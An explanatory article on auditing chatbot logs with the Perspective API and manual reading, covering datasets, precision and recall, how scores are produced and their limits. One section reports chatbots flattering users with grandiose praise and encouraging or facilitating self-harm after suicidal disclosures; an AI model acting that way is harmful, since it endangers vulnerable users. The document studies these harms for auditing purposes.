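# Detecting and categorising harmful content in chatbot logs with the Perspective API and manual inspection

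## What does it mean to audit a chatbot's logs for harmful content?

Auditing a chatbot's logs means studying stored conversations to find out how often the chatbot or its users wrote something harmful, and what kind of harm it was. Companies audit their own products this way, and academic researchers audit whatever logs they can obtain. Usually, a program called a scorer first gives each message a number for how likely it is to be toxic or otherwise harmful, and people then read some of the messages and judge for themselves. The most common scorer in research has been the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built to help news sites moderate their readers' comments.

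### What a log contains and who holds it

A chat log is the stored text of conversations between users and a chatbot. A turn is one message from either side, though some datasets count differently. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) counts a request and its reply as one turn, so its 2.6 million turns contain more than five million messages.

Besides the text, a record may include the time of each message and the version of the model that replied. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations from five services, but got timestamps only from ChatGPT and Grok, and model versions only from ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Without these details, researchers could not tell whether a change in the rate of harmful content came from a model update or from a change in who was using the service. In the WildChat data, for example, the share of toxic chatbot replies fell sharply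 after June 2023, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a model update that OpenAI made on 27 June.

Only the chatbot's operator has the complete log, so everyone else works with a sample, and how they collect it affects what it contains. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT, without an account, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for links to conversations that users had chosen to make public. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, took user messages from the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, asked for logs from people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, and obtained 19 usable sets.

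OpenAI's Moderation API, another scorer, flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 2.9% in ShareChat. People who publish their conversations, as in ShareChat, have probably held back those they don't want seen, while WildChat's free service without accounts probably attracts some users who want anonymity. Neither figure is the rate for ChatGPT use as a whole.

Developers also test chatbots before release. Those tests can show that a chatbot is capable of a harmful reply, but somebody has to look at the logs to learn how often it gives one. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, that it picks its test conversations because they are likely to draw out bad responses, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

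### Why a scorer and readers

Only the smallest logs can be read in full. The 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues exchanged 391,562 messages with their chatbots. At twenty seconds a message, one person would need nearly 2,200 hours to read them all once, which is more than a working year.

Reading a random sample is feasible but finds very little when the harm is rare, as it usually is in ordinary traffic. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 2,000 messages would contain one on average. This figure measures users' distress rather than bad replies, but it gives the order of magnitude. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai, estimated a similar rate for a different problem. By its estimates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day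 would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality, or fewer than one in a thousand.

Auditors first screen the messages with a program. Lin and colleagues ran 7,599 user messages through Perspective, set aside the 4,668 with very low scores as non-toxic, and labelled the remaining 2,931 by hand. On a trial set that people had already labelled, the same cutoff would have missed only one of 48 toxic messages. About 7% of user messages in their finished dataset were toxic. Other auditors instead read the messages with the highest scores.

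The program cannot do the whole job, because a score is only a number that a model computes from the text, and two models can score the same text quite differently. Zhao and colleagues ran the Moderation API and Detoxify, an open-source scorer, over the same user turns. Detoxify flagged 8.12% and the Moderation API 6.05%, but only 3.73% of turns got a flag from both. When the researchers checked by hand the turns that only one scorer had flagged, they found that most were toxic, so each scorer had missed a good deal that the other caught.

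The choice of scorer can even change how services rank. In the data of Yan and colleagues, Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies, the highest share of the five services. The Moderation API flagged 3.1%, which put Claude in the middle and Grok at the top. Both rates for Claude are uncertain because the sample had only 946 conversations. Still, an auditor who used only one of the scorers could not have noticed that the rankings differed.

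Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research effort behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggested, among other uses, helping human moderators choose what to review, which is roughly how an auditor uses it.

### Counting hits and misses

A few terms describe how well the two steps work together, and a small invented log is enough to define them. Suppose people have read all 1,000 messages in the log and judged 50 harmful. A scorer has also rated every message. The auditor has picked a threshold, the score at or above which a message counts as toxic, and 30 messages reach it.

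| | People judge it harmful | People judge it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the threshold | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Score below the threshold | 30 | 940 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The flag rate is the share of all messages that the scorer rates at or above the threshold, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Prevalence is the true share of messages that are harmful by the human standard the auditor has chosen, 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that people also judge harmful, 20 out of 30, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the scorer flags, 20 out of 50, or 40%.

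It is tempting to report the flag rate as if it were the prevalence. The two are linked by a simple identity:

flag rate = prevalence × recall ÷ precision

In the example, the flag rate is 5% × 0.40 ÷ 0.67, or 3%. The flag rate matches the prevalence only when precision and recall are equal. Here the scorer misses 30 harmful messages and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones, so the flag rate is too low. It would be too high if the scorer wrongly flagged more messages than it missed.

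Overall accuracy is no help either, because a program that never flagged anything would correctly classify about 950 of the 1,000 messages, and the scorer in the table correctly classifies only 960.

Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but it usually reduces precision because more harmless messages are flagged too. There is no agreed threshold, so a flag rate means little unless the scorer and threshold are reported with it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early test of language models, counted a text as toxic above a Perspective score of 0.5. Lin and colleagues used 0.7 when they tested Perspective, following the advice on its website. Zhao and colleagues used 0.1 with a different scorer, Detoxify.

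Precision is easier to measure than recall because it only requires reading the flagged messages. Moore and colleagues prompted a large language model to label messages, then read the ones it flagged in the most sensitive categories. The model marked 81 user messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers confirmed 69 of them, a precision of 85%. Of 133 messages marked as expressing violent thoughts, they confirmed 82, or 62%. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many harmful messages the program missed, and nobody has read the many messages it left unflagged. In the invented log, an auditor would have to read about 32 unflagged messages to find one harmful one.

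Precision falls when harmful messages are rare, and by more than most people expect. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At the 0.05% rate from above, a million messages would include 500 harmful ones. A scorer that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 450 correct flags and 9,995 false ones, for a precision of about 4%. This scorer is better than the one in the table on every measure except precision, but about 96% of the flagged messages a reviewer reads would be harmless.

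### Toxic wording, harmful content and broken rules

All of these figures depend on what people mean by "harmful", and three different things tend to get mixed up under that word.

Perspective was built to detect toxic wording. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make people leave the discussion. This definition suits a comment section, where one reader's insult can drive another away, but it fits a private conversation with a chatbot less well. A user who swears at a chatbot over a broken spreadsheet is being rude without hurting anyone. Lin and colleagues also point out that people on social media mostly state their views, while people talking to chatbots ask questions and give instructions, so a request that looks friendly can have a toxic purpose.

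Harmful content is text that can hurt someone, however it is worded. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain a lot of it, much of it friendly in tone. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, telling one that an idea was the sort that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Such praise is polite, but it may do real damage to someone who is losing touch with reality. After users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. There were only 69 messages with such disclosures, and the participants came forward because something had gone wrong, so the percentage cannot be generalised to all chatbots. It does show that the worst content in a log need not be hostile. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025), a study of a Chinese chatbot called Comment Robert, found low average Perspective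 scores, but manual inspection revealed jokes that users took as mockery.

Harmful content is also different from content that breaks the operator's rules. Operators forbid some things that hurt nobody in particular, and they may have no rule against flattery, which can do harm. Of the user turns in WildChat that the Moderation API flagged, 88.51% were sexual. Some of these may be harmful and some may be fiction that an adult wanted to write, and an auditor can't tell which from the flag alone.

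A confirmed policy breach also does not establish how dangerous someone is. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled an account belonging to the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge attack in British Columbia. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and reviewers then had to decide both whether it had broken the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. The letter adds that OpenAI has since revised its criteria and would now refer the account based on the same conversations.

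An auditor therefore has to define "harmful" before counting messages. If the 50 harmful messages in the table were counted because they were rude, changing the definition to "messages that encourage self-harm" would change the prevalence, precision and recall, even though the same 30 messages would be flagged.

### From comment sections to chatbots

Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017. The launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, offered it to news sites that were struggling to check comments by hand. The New York Times was reviewing 11,000 comments a day and could open comments on only about a tenth of its articles. The Times and Wikipedia had already been working with the tool for months, Fortune (2017) reported. Researchers began using it on language models in 2020 with *RealToxicityPrompts*, which gives a model the beginning of a sentence and scores what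 it writes next. They used Perspective because they had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, far too much for people to label. By 2022, *Why So Toxic?* was applying it to chatbot replies, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a broad suite of tests, included it. The suite's creators preferred it to newer detectors because other researchers had already examined it closely and its limitations were well known. Jigsaw's engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, told Tech Brew in *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used *RealToxicityPrompts*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

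The Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved, there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and its own mission is moving on to new challenges. It stopped taking requests for access after February 2026 and is offering no direct help with migration, though it notes that other tools have taken inspiration from Perspective. After the closure, researchers will not be able to get Perspective scores for new chat logs, but they will still be able to compare a new scorer with Perspective on 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, for which Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores.

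## How does the Perspective API produce a score, and what does the score mean?

The Perspective API takes a piece of text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each quality the auditor requests. The scores come from a neural network that Jigsaw trained on online comments labelled by paid raters. Jigsaw and its critics disagree about what the scores mean, and the answer affects what an auditor can conclude from a scored log.

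### The request and the response

To score a message, an auditor's program sends it to Google's servers with a list of attributes, the qualities that Perspective scores separately. The program can also name the language; otherwise the service tries to detect it and returns an error if it can't. The March 2020 revision of Google's technical description of the interface lists the other options, including doNotStore, which makes the service delete the text after returning the scores. Auditors of chat logs have good reason to set this option, because people tell chatbots private things and Jigsaw has drawn training data from text that clients sent without it.

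The response gives a summary score for each attribute, which applies to the whole text. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, for example, gets 0.9 for toxicity. The response can also contain span scores, which apply to parts of the text. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that *RealToxicityPrompts* uses the summary score, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) uses the first span score. This is one reason why toxicity figures from the two are not comparable, although both come from Perspective.

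### What the attributes cover

Six attributes had passed Jigsaw's testing for real-world use by 2021, according to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study of Perspective based on interviews, documentation and code. Two more in the table below were still experimental. The table's definitions follow the documentation of the *perspective package*, a tool for calling the API from the programming language R.

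| Attribute | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that would probably drive people away |
| Severe toxicity | The kind of comment that raters called "very toxic"; friendly swearing affects this score much less |
| Identity attack | Negative or hateful comments aimed at someone because of their identity |
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative comments about a person or group |
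| Profanity | Swear words and other obscene language |
| Threat | A stated intention to hurt a person or group |
| Sexually explicit (experimental) | References to sexual acts or body parts, and other lewd content |
| Flirtation (experimental) | Chat-up lines, compliments on someone's looks, sexual innuendo |

Jigsaw also built eight experimental attributes from the New York Times's archive of 16 million moderated comments. Seven cover attacks on an article's author, attacks on another commenter, and comments that are incoherent, inflammatory, obscene, spam or insubstantial. The eighth estimates how likely the newspaper's moderators are to reject a comment.

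Each attribute has its own score, and the toxicity score is not a total of the others. Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw never explained how the attributes relate to toxicity or to one another, or whether they are meant to cover every kind of toxic comment. The attributes omit some harms that can occur in a chat log, such as encouraging self-harm, giving dangerous advice or feeding a delusion. An auditor has no reason to expect a high score for a reply that does one of these things unless its wording is also rude, sexual or threatening.

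### The question the raters answered

Jigsaw got its original English labels from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. According to Rieder and Skop, workers first had to pass a test on comments with known answers. At least ten of them then rated each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". They also marked whether it was obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity. Jigsaw combined their answers into a single label.

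Part of the training data is public. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which 5,000 crowd workers rated, and about two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Conversation AI acknowledges that the models also learned from comments whose owners did not want them published. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the full training set.

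The raters' definition of toxicity differed slightly from Jigsaw's public one. Their instructions described a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues read this as a change from "and" to "or". The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but raters could call a comment toxic if it met either condition.

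If a user swears at a chatbot over a broken spreadsheet, the message meets the raters' test because it is rude. It falls outside the published definition, though, because it drives nobody out of a discussion. An auditor who quotes the published definition beside a flag rate therefore describes a narrower kind of message than the scorer was trained to detect.

Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away. They cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. Some readers may leave because of an insult while others stay to follow the argument. If so, whether a comment is toxic in Jigsaw's sense depends partly on who is reading it, which can't be determined from the text alone.

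### How the model turns text into a number

Jigsaw has used several models. Its early research model counted the words in a comment and ignored their order. A later version represented each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, so that words with similar meanings had similar lists. Such a model has trouble with misspellings and disguised insults because spellings like "id1ot" are not in its vocabulary.

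Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a replacement that has no vocabulary. It works on bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes up one byte and a Chinese character usually three. The model first converts each byte into a list of numbers. Around each position it then forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, gives each block a weight, and adds them up:

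combined representation at position *i* = Σ (weight of block size *b* at *i*) × (representation of that block), for *b* = 1 to 4

The four weights sum to 1. The model learns during training how to set them, so it can group letters in whatever way helps with the task. It then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the sequence's length and saves time. The shortened sequence passes through a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, which combines information from the whole text. A final layer converts the result into one number between 0 and 1 for each attribute.

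The team trained the model in two stages. In the first, they hid stretches of text, averaging 20 bytes, and trained the model to fill them in. Half of this text came from web pages in many languages and half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. In the second stage, they trained it on 38 million labelled records. To make these, they took text that clients had sent to Perspective, translated it into several languages and gave it to human raters. A disproportionate share of the records was in English.

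Lees and colleagues tested the model mainly by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The larger version of the new model averaged 0.919 across twelve languages, compared with 0.840 for an earlier in-house multilingual model. Most of the gain was in languages other than English. In English, the new model scored 0.977, compared with 0.974 for the Perspective model then in service and 0.982 for the in-house model.

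The byte-based design also helped with disguised spelling. When the team replaced letters in English comments with lookalikes, such as "@" for "a", every model got worse, but the new one outperformed the others at every level of disguise. The new model did much worse on covert toxicity, which is harm expressed in polite, joking or neutral wording. Even after extra training on examples of covert toxicity, its AUC was only 0.607, which is a poor result for chatbot audits because chatbots' harmful replies are often polite.

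The new model went live on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages. Lees and colleagues planned to move the existing languages, including English, to it over time. Jigsaw's research page now describes the new model as the one Perspective uses, but does not give the date English moved.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Google and Jigsaw have explained the score in at least three ways. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub question, a toxicity score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" would mean that eight out of ten people would find it toxic. Google's interface description instead defines a probability score as the "level of confidence in the attribute label". Early on, Conversation AI described the score more loosely, as reflecting how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic.

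The eight-in-ten reading has a reasonable basis in how such models learn. Suppose eight of ten raters call a comment toxic and the training label is accordingly 0.8. Lees and colleagues used a standard penalty called cross-entropy, which for a label *y* and a score *p* is

penalty = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals *y*, so over many similar comments the best score is the average share of raters who objected. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments* reported that each comment in Jigsaw's Civil Comments data went to between three and ten raters, and that the aim was to predict the probability that an individual would find it toxic.

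The score can be read as a share of raters only if the training labels are also shares. If Jigsaw instead reduced ten raters' answers to a single yes or no, the model would estimate the probability of a yes, and a comment that six in ten raters disliked could score close to 1. The scored texts also have to resemble the training comments, and private conversations with a chatbot mostly do not.

Hartmann and colleagues raise a further objection. According to release notes that Jigsaw published in 2017, it adjusted the scores using a collection of text that was half toxic and half non-toxic. No ordinary log looks like that. A short calculation shows how much difference this can make. Assume that, in the evenly split collection, 80% of texts scoring 0.8 were toxic. Such a score is then four times as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. For a log with a different prevalence, Bayes'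 rule gives

odds that the message is toxic = [score ÷ (1 − score)] × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)]

In a log where 5% of messages are toxic, a message scoring 0.8 has odds of 4 × 5/95 of being toxic, or a probability of about 17%. Where 1% are toxic, the probability is about 4%. These figures are illustrative, because the calculation assumes that the log's toxic and harmless messages resemble those in Jigsaw's collection. But they show why an auditor can't take a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a message is harmful, or average a log's scores to estimate what share of its messages are harmful.

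The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. The share of readers who would object to "You are an idiot" does not depend on how many other insults are in the log, so the even split does not by itself disprove the eight-in-ten reading. Testing that reading requires comparing scores with people's judgements. Vidgen, Hale and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, using tweets aimed at candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They found that the raw scores of Perspective and another classifier agreed poorly with human evaluations, so they labelled some of the tweets and used the labels to convert the scores into more realistic probabilities. An auditor of chat logs would likewise have to label some of the messages and use those labels to convert the scores.

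Even if a score of 0.8 correctly meant that eight in ten people would call a comment toxic, it would not specify which people. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and those who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic, so a single score cannot match the share of people in every group who would do so.

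The score also does not measure severity, as Rieder and Skop note. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss. Even the severe toxicity score is only the probability that the text belongs with the comments raters called "very toxic".

The scores are more dependable for ranking messages than as probabilities. AUC depends only on the ranking, and would be the same if every score were halved, so the high AUCs that Lees and colleagues report are evidence that toxic comments tend to score above harmless ones. An auditor can therefore use the scores to decide which messages to read first, and can choose a threshold by checking messages on either side of it, without treating any score as a probability.

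### Missing context and the 501-character limit

Perspective scores each text by itself. Google's description of the API includes an optional field for context, such as an article or the previous messages, but Rieder and Skop found that the models classify single texts without it. The original raters did not see the surrounding conversation either.

Perspective scores the sentence without the preceding conversation, which is a serious limitation for chatbot logs. "Yes, I think you should do it tonight" is good advice to someone putting off a phone call but terrible advice to someone who has just described a plan for suicide, and Perspective gives both replies the same score.

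People judge toxicity differently when they can see the context. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters judged a larger share of samples toxic when they had context. Jigsaw's research page summarises a study in which context made some posts seem more toxic and others less, but giving the same context to toxicity classifiers did not improve them. That study used online comments, with only the previous comment as context, so its findings may not apply to a long exchange with a chatbot.

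Hartmann and colleagues, citing Talas and Hutchings (2023), report that the API scored only the first 501 characters of each input and that this limit is missing from the published documentation. The R package's documentation gives a limit of 3,000 bytes per request. A text between the two limits can therefore be accepted but receive a score based only on its opening.

The 501-character cut-off is about 85 words in English. A 400-word chatbot reply has roughly 2,400 characters, so about four-fifths of it doesn't affect the score. Chatbots often begin with a friendly acknowledgement or a caution before getting to the substance, so the harmful part may well be in the unscored text. Because user messages tend to be shorter, a larger share of their text is scored. The cut-off may therefore partly explain why an auditor finds more toxicity in user messages than in chatbot replies. Splitting replies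 into pieces before scoring avoids the problem, but it gives longer replies more chances to cross the threshold.

The limit may be fewer characters in other scripts. Lees and colleagues trained their model on sequences of at most 512 bytes, which is close enough to 501 characters to suggest a connection. If the limit is in bytes, a Chinese or Japanese reply would reach it after about 170 characters.

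### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw updated its models from time to time, and clients could not request an older version. It warned in its announcement group that it could not notify users of every update and that scores might change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring old text with the API.

The Perspective API scored the sentence openings in *RealToxicityPrompts* before September 2020. When the openings were rescored in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper that reports the rescoring calls this a 49% reduction, but its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

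Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose for swear words inside longer words, such as "assloads". One would expect these changes if Perspective had switched from a word-based model to the byte-based one for English, although Pozzobon and colleagues do not identify the cause.

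The drop would probably be smaller in an ordinary log. *RealToxicityPrompts* took equal numbers of sentences from four bands of the old scores, so the dataset contained unusually many texts that the old model had wrongly scored as toxic. A better model was bound to score many of them lower.

HELM's maintainers scored each language model's output when they added the model, and kept the result. In April 2023, when HELM had been online for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output for all 37 models. On HELM's main toxicity measure, 13 models got a different result and 24 changed rank. The top ranks barely changed, but OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is the least toxic.

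A company that audits its chatbot every few months could make the same mistake if it compares this year's flag rate with last year's stored figure, because a change in the scorer can look like a change in the chatbot. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of scoring and keeping a fixed set of texts to rescore each time. If the scores of the fixed set change, the earlier logs need rescoring too, which will be impossible once Perspective closes.

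### When the same tool filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by what the researchers did with Perspective. The first author labelled the papers by hand and used a language model to cross-check the labels.

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to test or compare others with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
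| Filtering the training data of language models | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 (58%) used Perspective to measure or filter something else, so its mistakes carried over into their results. Some researchers also used it to measure things it was not built for. Gervais and colleagues (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared its scores with human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Across all thresholds, the highest F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.33.

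The 83 papers that tested Perspective are weaker evidence that it detects toxicity than their number suggests, because many toxicity datasets use Jigsaw's own annotation scheme. High agreement with such a dataset shows that the model learned the scheme, but not whether the scheme captures what people mean by toxicity.

Developers also create circularity when they use Perspective both to build a language model and to grade it. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering out training text that Perspective flagged. Suppose Perspective wrongly gives high scores to harmless posts in which people mention being gay, an error that Jigsaw documented in an early version. The filter removes those posts, so the model writes less text like them. Perspective then gives the model's output lower scores, and the developers record an improvement. Perspective also misses veiled hostility when it filters the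 training data and again when it grades the output.

A low flag rate is therefore weaker evidence that a chatbot produces little harmful content when its developer used the same scorer in training. The chatbot may have become less harmful, or it may just avoid the wording that the scorer penalises. Only people reading the messages can tell which. Hartmann and colleagues concede that their evidence for this loop between training and evaluation is qualitative. They have not measured how much it distorts published results.

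### The case for Perspective

Researchers had good practical reasons to choose Perspective. It was free and usually responded in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw would raise a user's quota on request. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian and Korean. Hartmann and colleagues report that Tonneau and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective detected hate speech poorly in a realistic sample of tweets, but still better than the models academics had built.

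The Perspective API was also unusually open for a commercial product. Jigsaw published training data, research papers, a description of the model's design and tests of its biases, and ran a public competition to reduce one of the biases it had found. Rieder and Skop reconstructed much of the system from this material, which they could not have done for the moderation tools inside large social media platforms. However, when they wrote, the only public model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose and performance, was for the English toxicity model, and they found no information about the training data for most other languages.

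This record can make Perspective look worse than its rivals, because critics can only document the faults they can find. Hartmann and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from the amount of criticism in their paper that Perspective was worse than "tools nobody can inspect". An auditor who switches to a closed scorer with no published faults may have chosen one that fewer people have been able to check.

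## How are chat logs prepared, scored and divided for reading?

Before anyone reads a message, an auditor has to obtain a log, remove personal data, decide what to count, score the text and choose which messages to inspect manually. Each step affects the final figures or what they can be compared with.

### Obtaining the logs

Chatbot operators publish little from their own records. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of WildChat, recent company reports on chatbot use do not mention erotic content. Yet most of the user turns that OpenAI's scorer flagged in WildChat were sexual.

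Public demos like WildChat's give outsiders access to conversations, but power users can supply a large share of them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that power users were more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of chats with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) recruited people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and received 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 of them. The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used their right under European data protection law to get their records from OpenAI.

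People who donate their chat logs differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats with participants who did not. Donors tended to have used chatbots for longer, to disclose more about themselves and to be single. People with higher well-being and those who used the chatbot most intensively were less likely to donate. The researchers adjusted their results with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and corrects for it. Donors could also delete sensitive passages before sending their chats, and this correction cannot recover the deleted text.

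Researchers then discard some of what they receive. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* excluded some users, including those who had sent ten messages or fewer, and kept 1,057. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, kept 145 of 553 donated transcripts after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. This filtering made sense for a study of vulnerable users, but an auditor who used it when looking for sexual or violent content would probably discard much of that content.

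Screenshots that users post on social media can be collected by anyone, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) gathered 39,554 screenshots of chatbot conversations from Reddit forums about companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. An AI model transcribed them, with about 90% accuracy in a check of 200 screenshots. OpenAI's moderation scorer then rated the text. In 26.78% of the dialogues, at least one message scored above 0.5 for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm.

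The one-quarter rate of harmful content in these screenshots can't be generalised to all conversations with companion apps, because people tend to post exchanges that are unusual. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection overrepresents extreme ones. Forum users also encourage such posts. When the researchers sorted the comments under chatbot messages that had scored as harmful, the most prominent theme was humour and entertainment.

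Selection can also lower the rate of harmful content, as it probably did in ShareChat. People may share a chat to send a colleague a useful answer or to post a shocking one to a forum, so an auditor needs to know why people shared the logs as well as where they came from.

### Removing personal data and cleaning the text

People type names, addresses and medical details into chatbots, so an auditor should remove these before sending the logs to an outside scoring service. Perspective's doNotStore option is not enough, because the text still reaches Google's servers.

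Yan and colleagues used Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds and removes names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and similar details. They then had a language model check for anything Presidio had missed. Other tools replace each name or place with a generic label. If every name gets the same label, a reader may not be able to tell whether a threat is aimed at the user's former partner or at a character in a story. Numbered labels avoid this problem because each person keeps the same one throughout a conversation.

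Researchers often clean the text further, which can remove evidence. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online advice about technology-facilitated abuse, stripped links, hashtags and emojis from Reddit comments before scoring them with Perspective. It also dropped comments that were not in English or contained only punctuation, leaving 10,845 of 11,875. An emoji can turn an insult into a joke or a polite sentence into a taunt, so human readers should get the original text.

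Dropping unsupported languages can exclude a large share of a chat log. Detoxify supports only some of the 95 languages in ShareChat, so Yan and colleagues could use it on only 104,107 of their 142,808 conversations. Their Detoxify rates exclude the other 27%.

### Choosing what to count

An auditor can count single turns, exchanges (a user's message and the reply to it) or whole conversations. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a conversation, the flag rate for conversations is usually much higher than the rate for turns.

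The 26.78% of Reddit screenshot dialogues that were flagged cannot be compared directly with the 2.9% of user turns that OpenAI's scorer flagged in ShareChat, because part of the gap comes from counting dialogues instead of turns. The screenshots contained 216,345 turns, with an average of 5.47 per dialogue, which makes about 39,550 dialogues. About 10,600 of these were flagged. If each flagged dialogue had only one flagged turn, 4.9% of all turns would be flagged. The true share is higher because some dialogues had several flagged turns.

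Scoring single turns and combining the results afterwards is usually best. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* scored each comment, then recorded whether each thread contained any flagged comments and how many. An auditor who scores a whole conversation as one text can't recover the scores for individual turns later. With Perspective, the score would also reflect only the first 501 characters.

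A few long conversations can dominate a rate based on turns. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, the 47 Replika transcripts averaged 564 turns and the 98 Character.AI transcripts averaged 64, so the Replika set had about four times as many turns in about half as many transcripts. Reporting the share of users with at least one flagged turn, alongside the share of turns flagged, shows whether the harm is widespread or comes from a few people.

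### Scoring users and chatbots separately

A single rate for the whole log doesn't show whether users or the chatbot wrote the harmful messages. In ShareChat, Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user turns and 1.6% of chatbot turns, but OpenAI's scorer flagged 2.9% and 3.2%. An auditor should therefore report separate rates for users and chatbots, and check messages by hand before concluding that either side is worse.

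Separate scores also make it possible to study how a chatbot responds to different kinds of message. Si and colleagues did this in *Why So Toxic?*, although they did not use real chat logs. They took comments of 5 to 20 words from Reddit and from /pol/, a 4chan politics board known for its toxicity, and fed them to two early chatbots, BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot. Each comment served as a query and got one reply. Perspective scored both, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. They then sorted the exchanges into four categories. The results for the 4chan comments were:

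| Query and reply | BlenderBot-small | TwitterBot |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic query, toxic reply | 3.17% | 4.30% |
| Toxic query, non-toxic reply | 24.98% | 23.87% |
| Non-toxic query, toxic reply | 5.21% | 2.68% |
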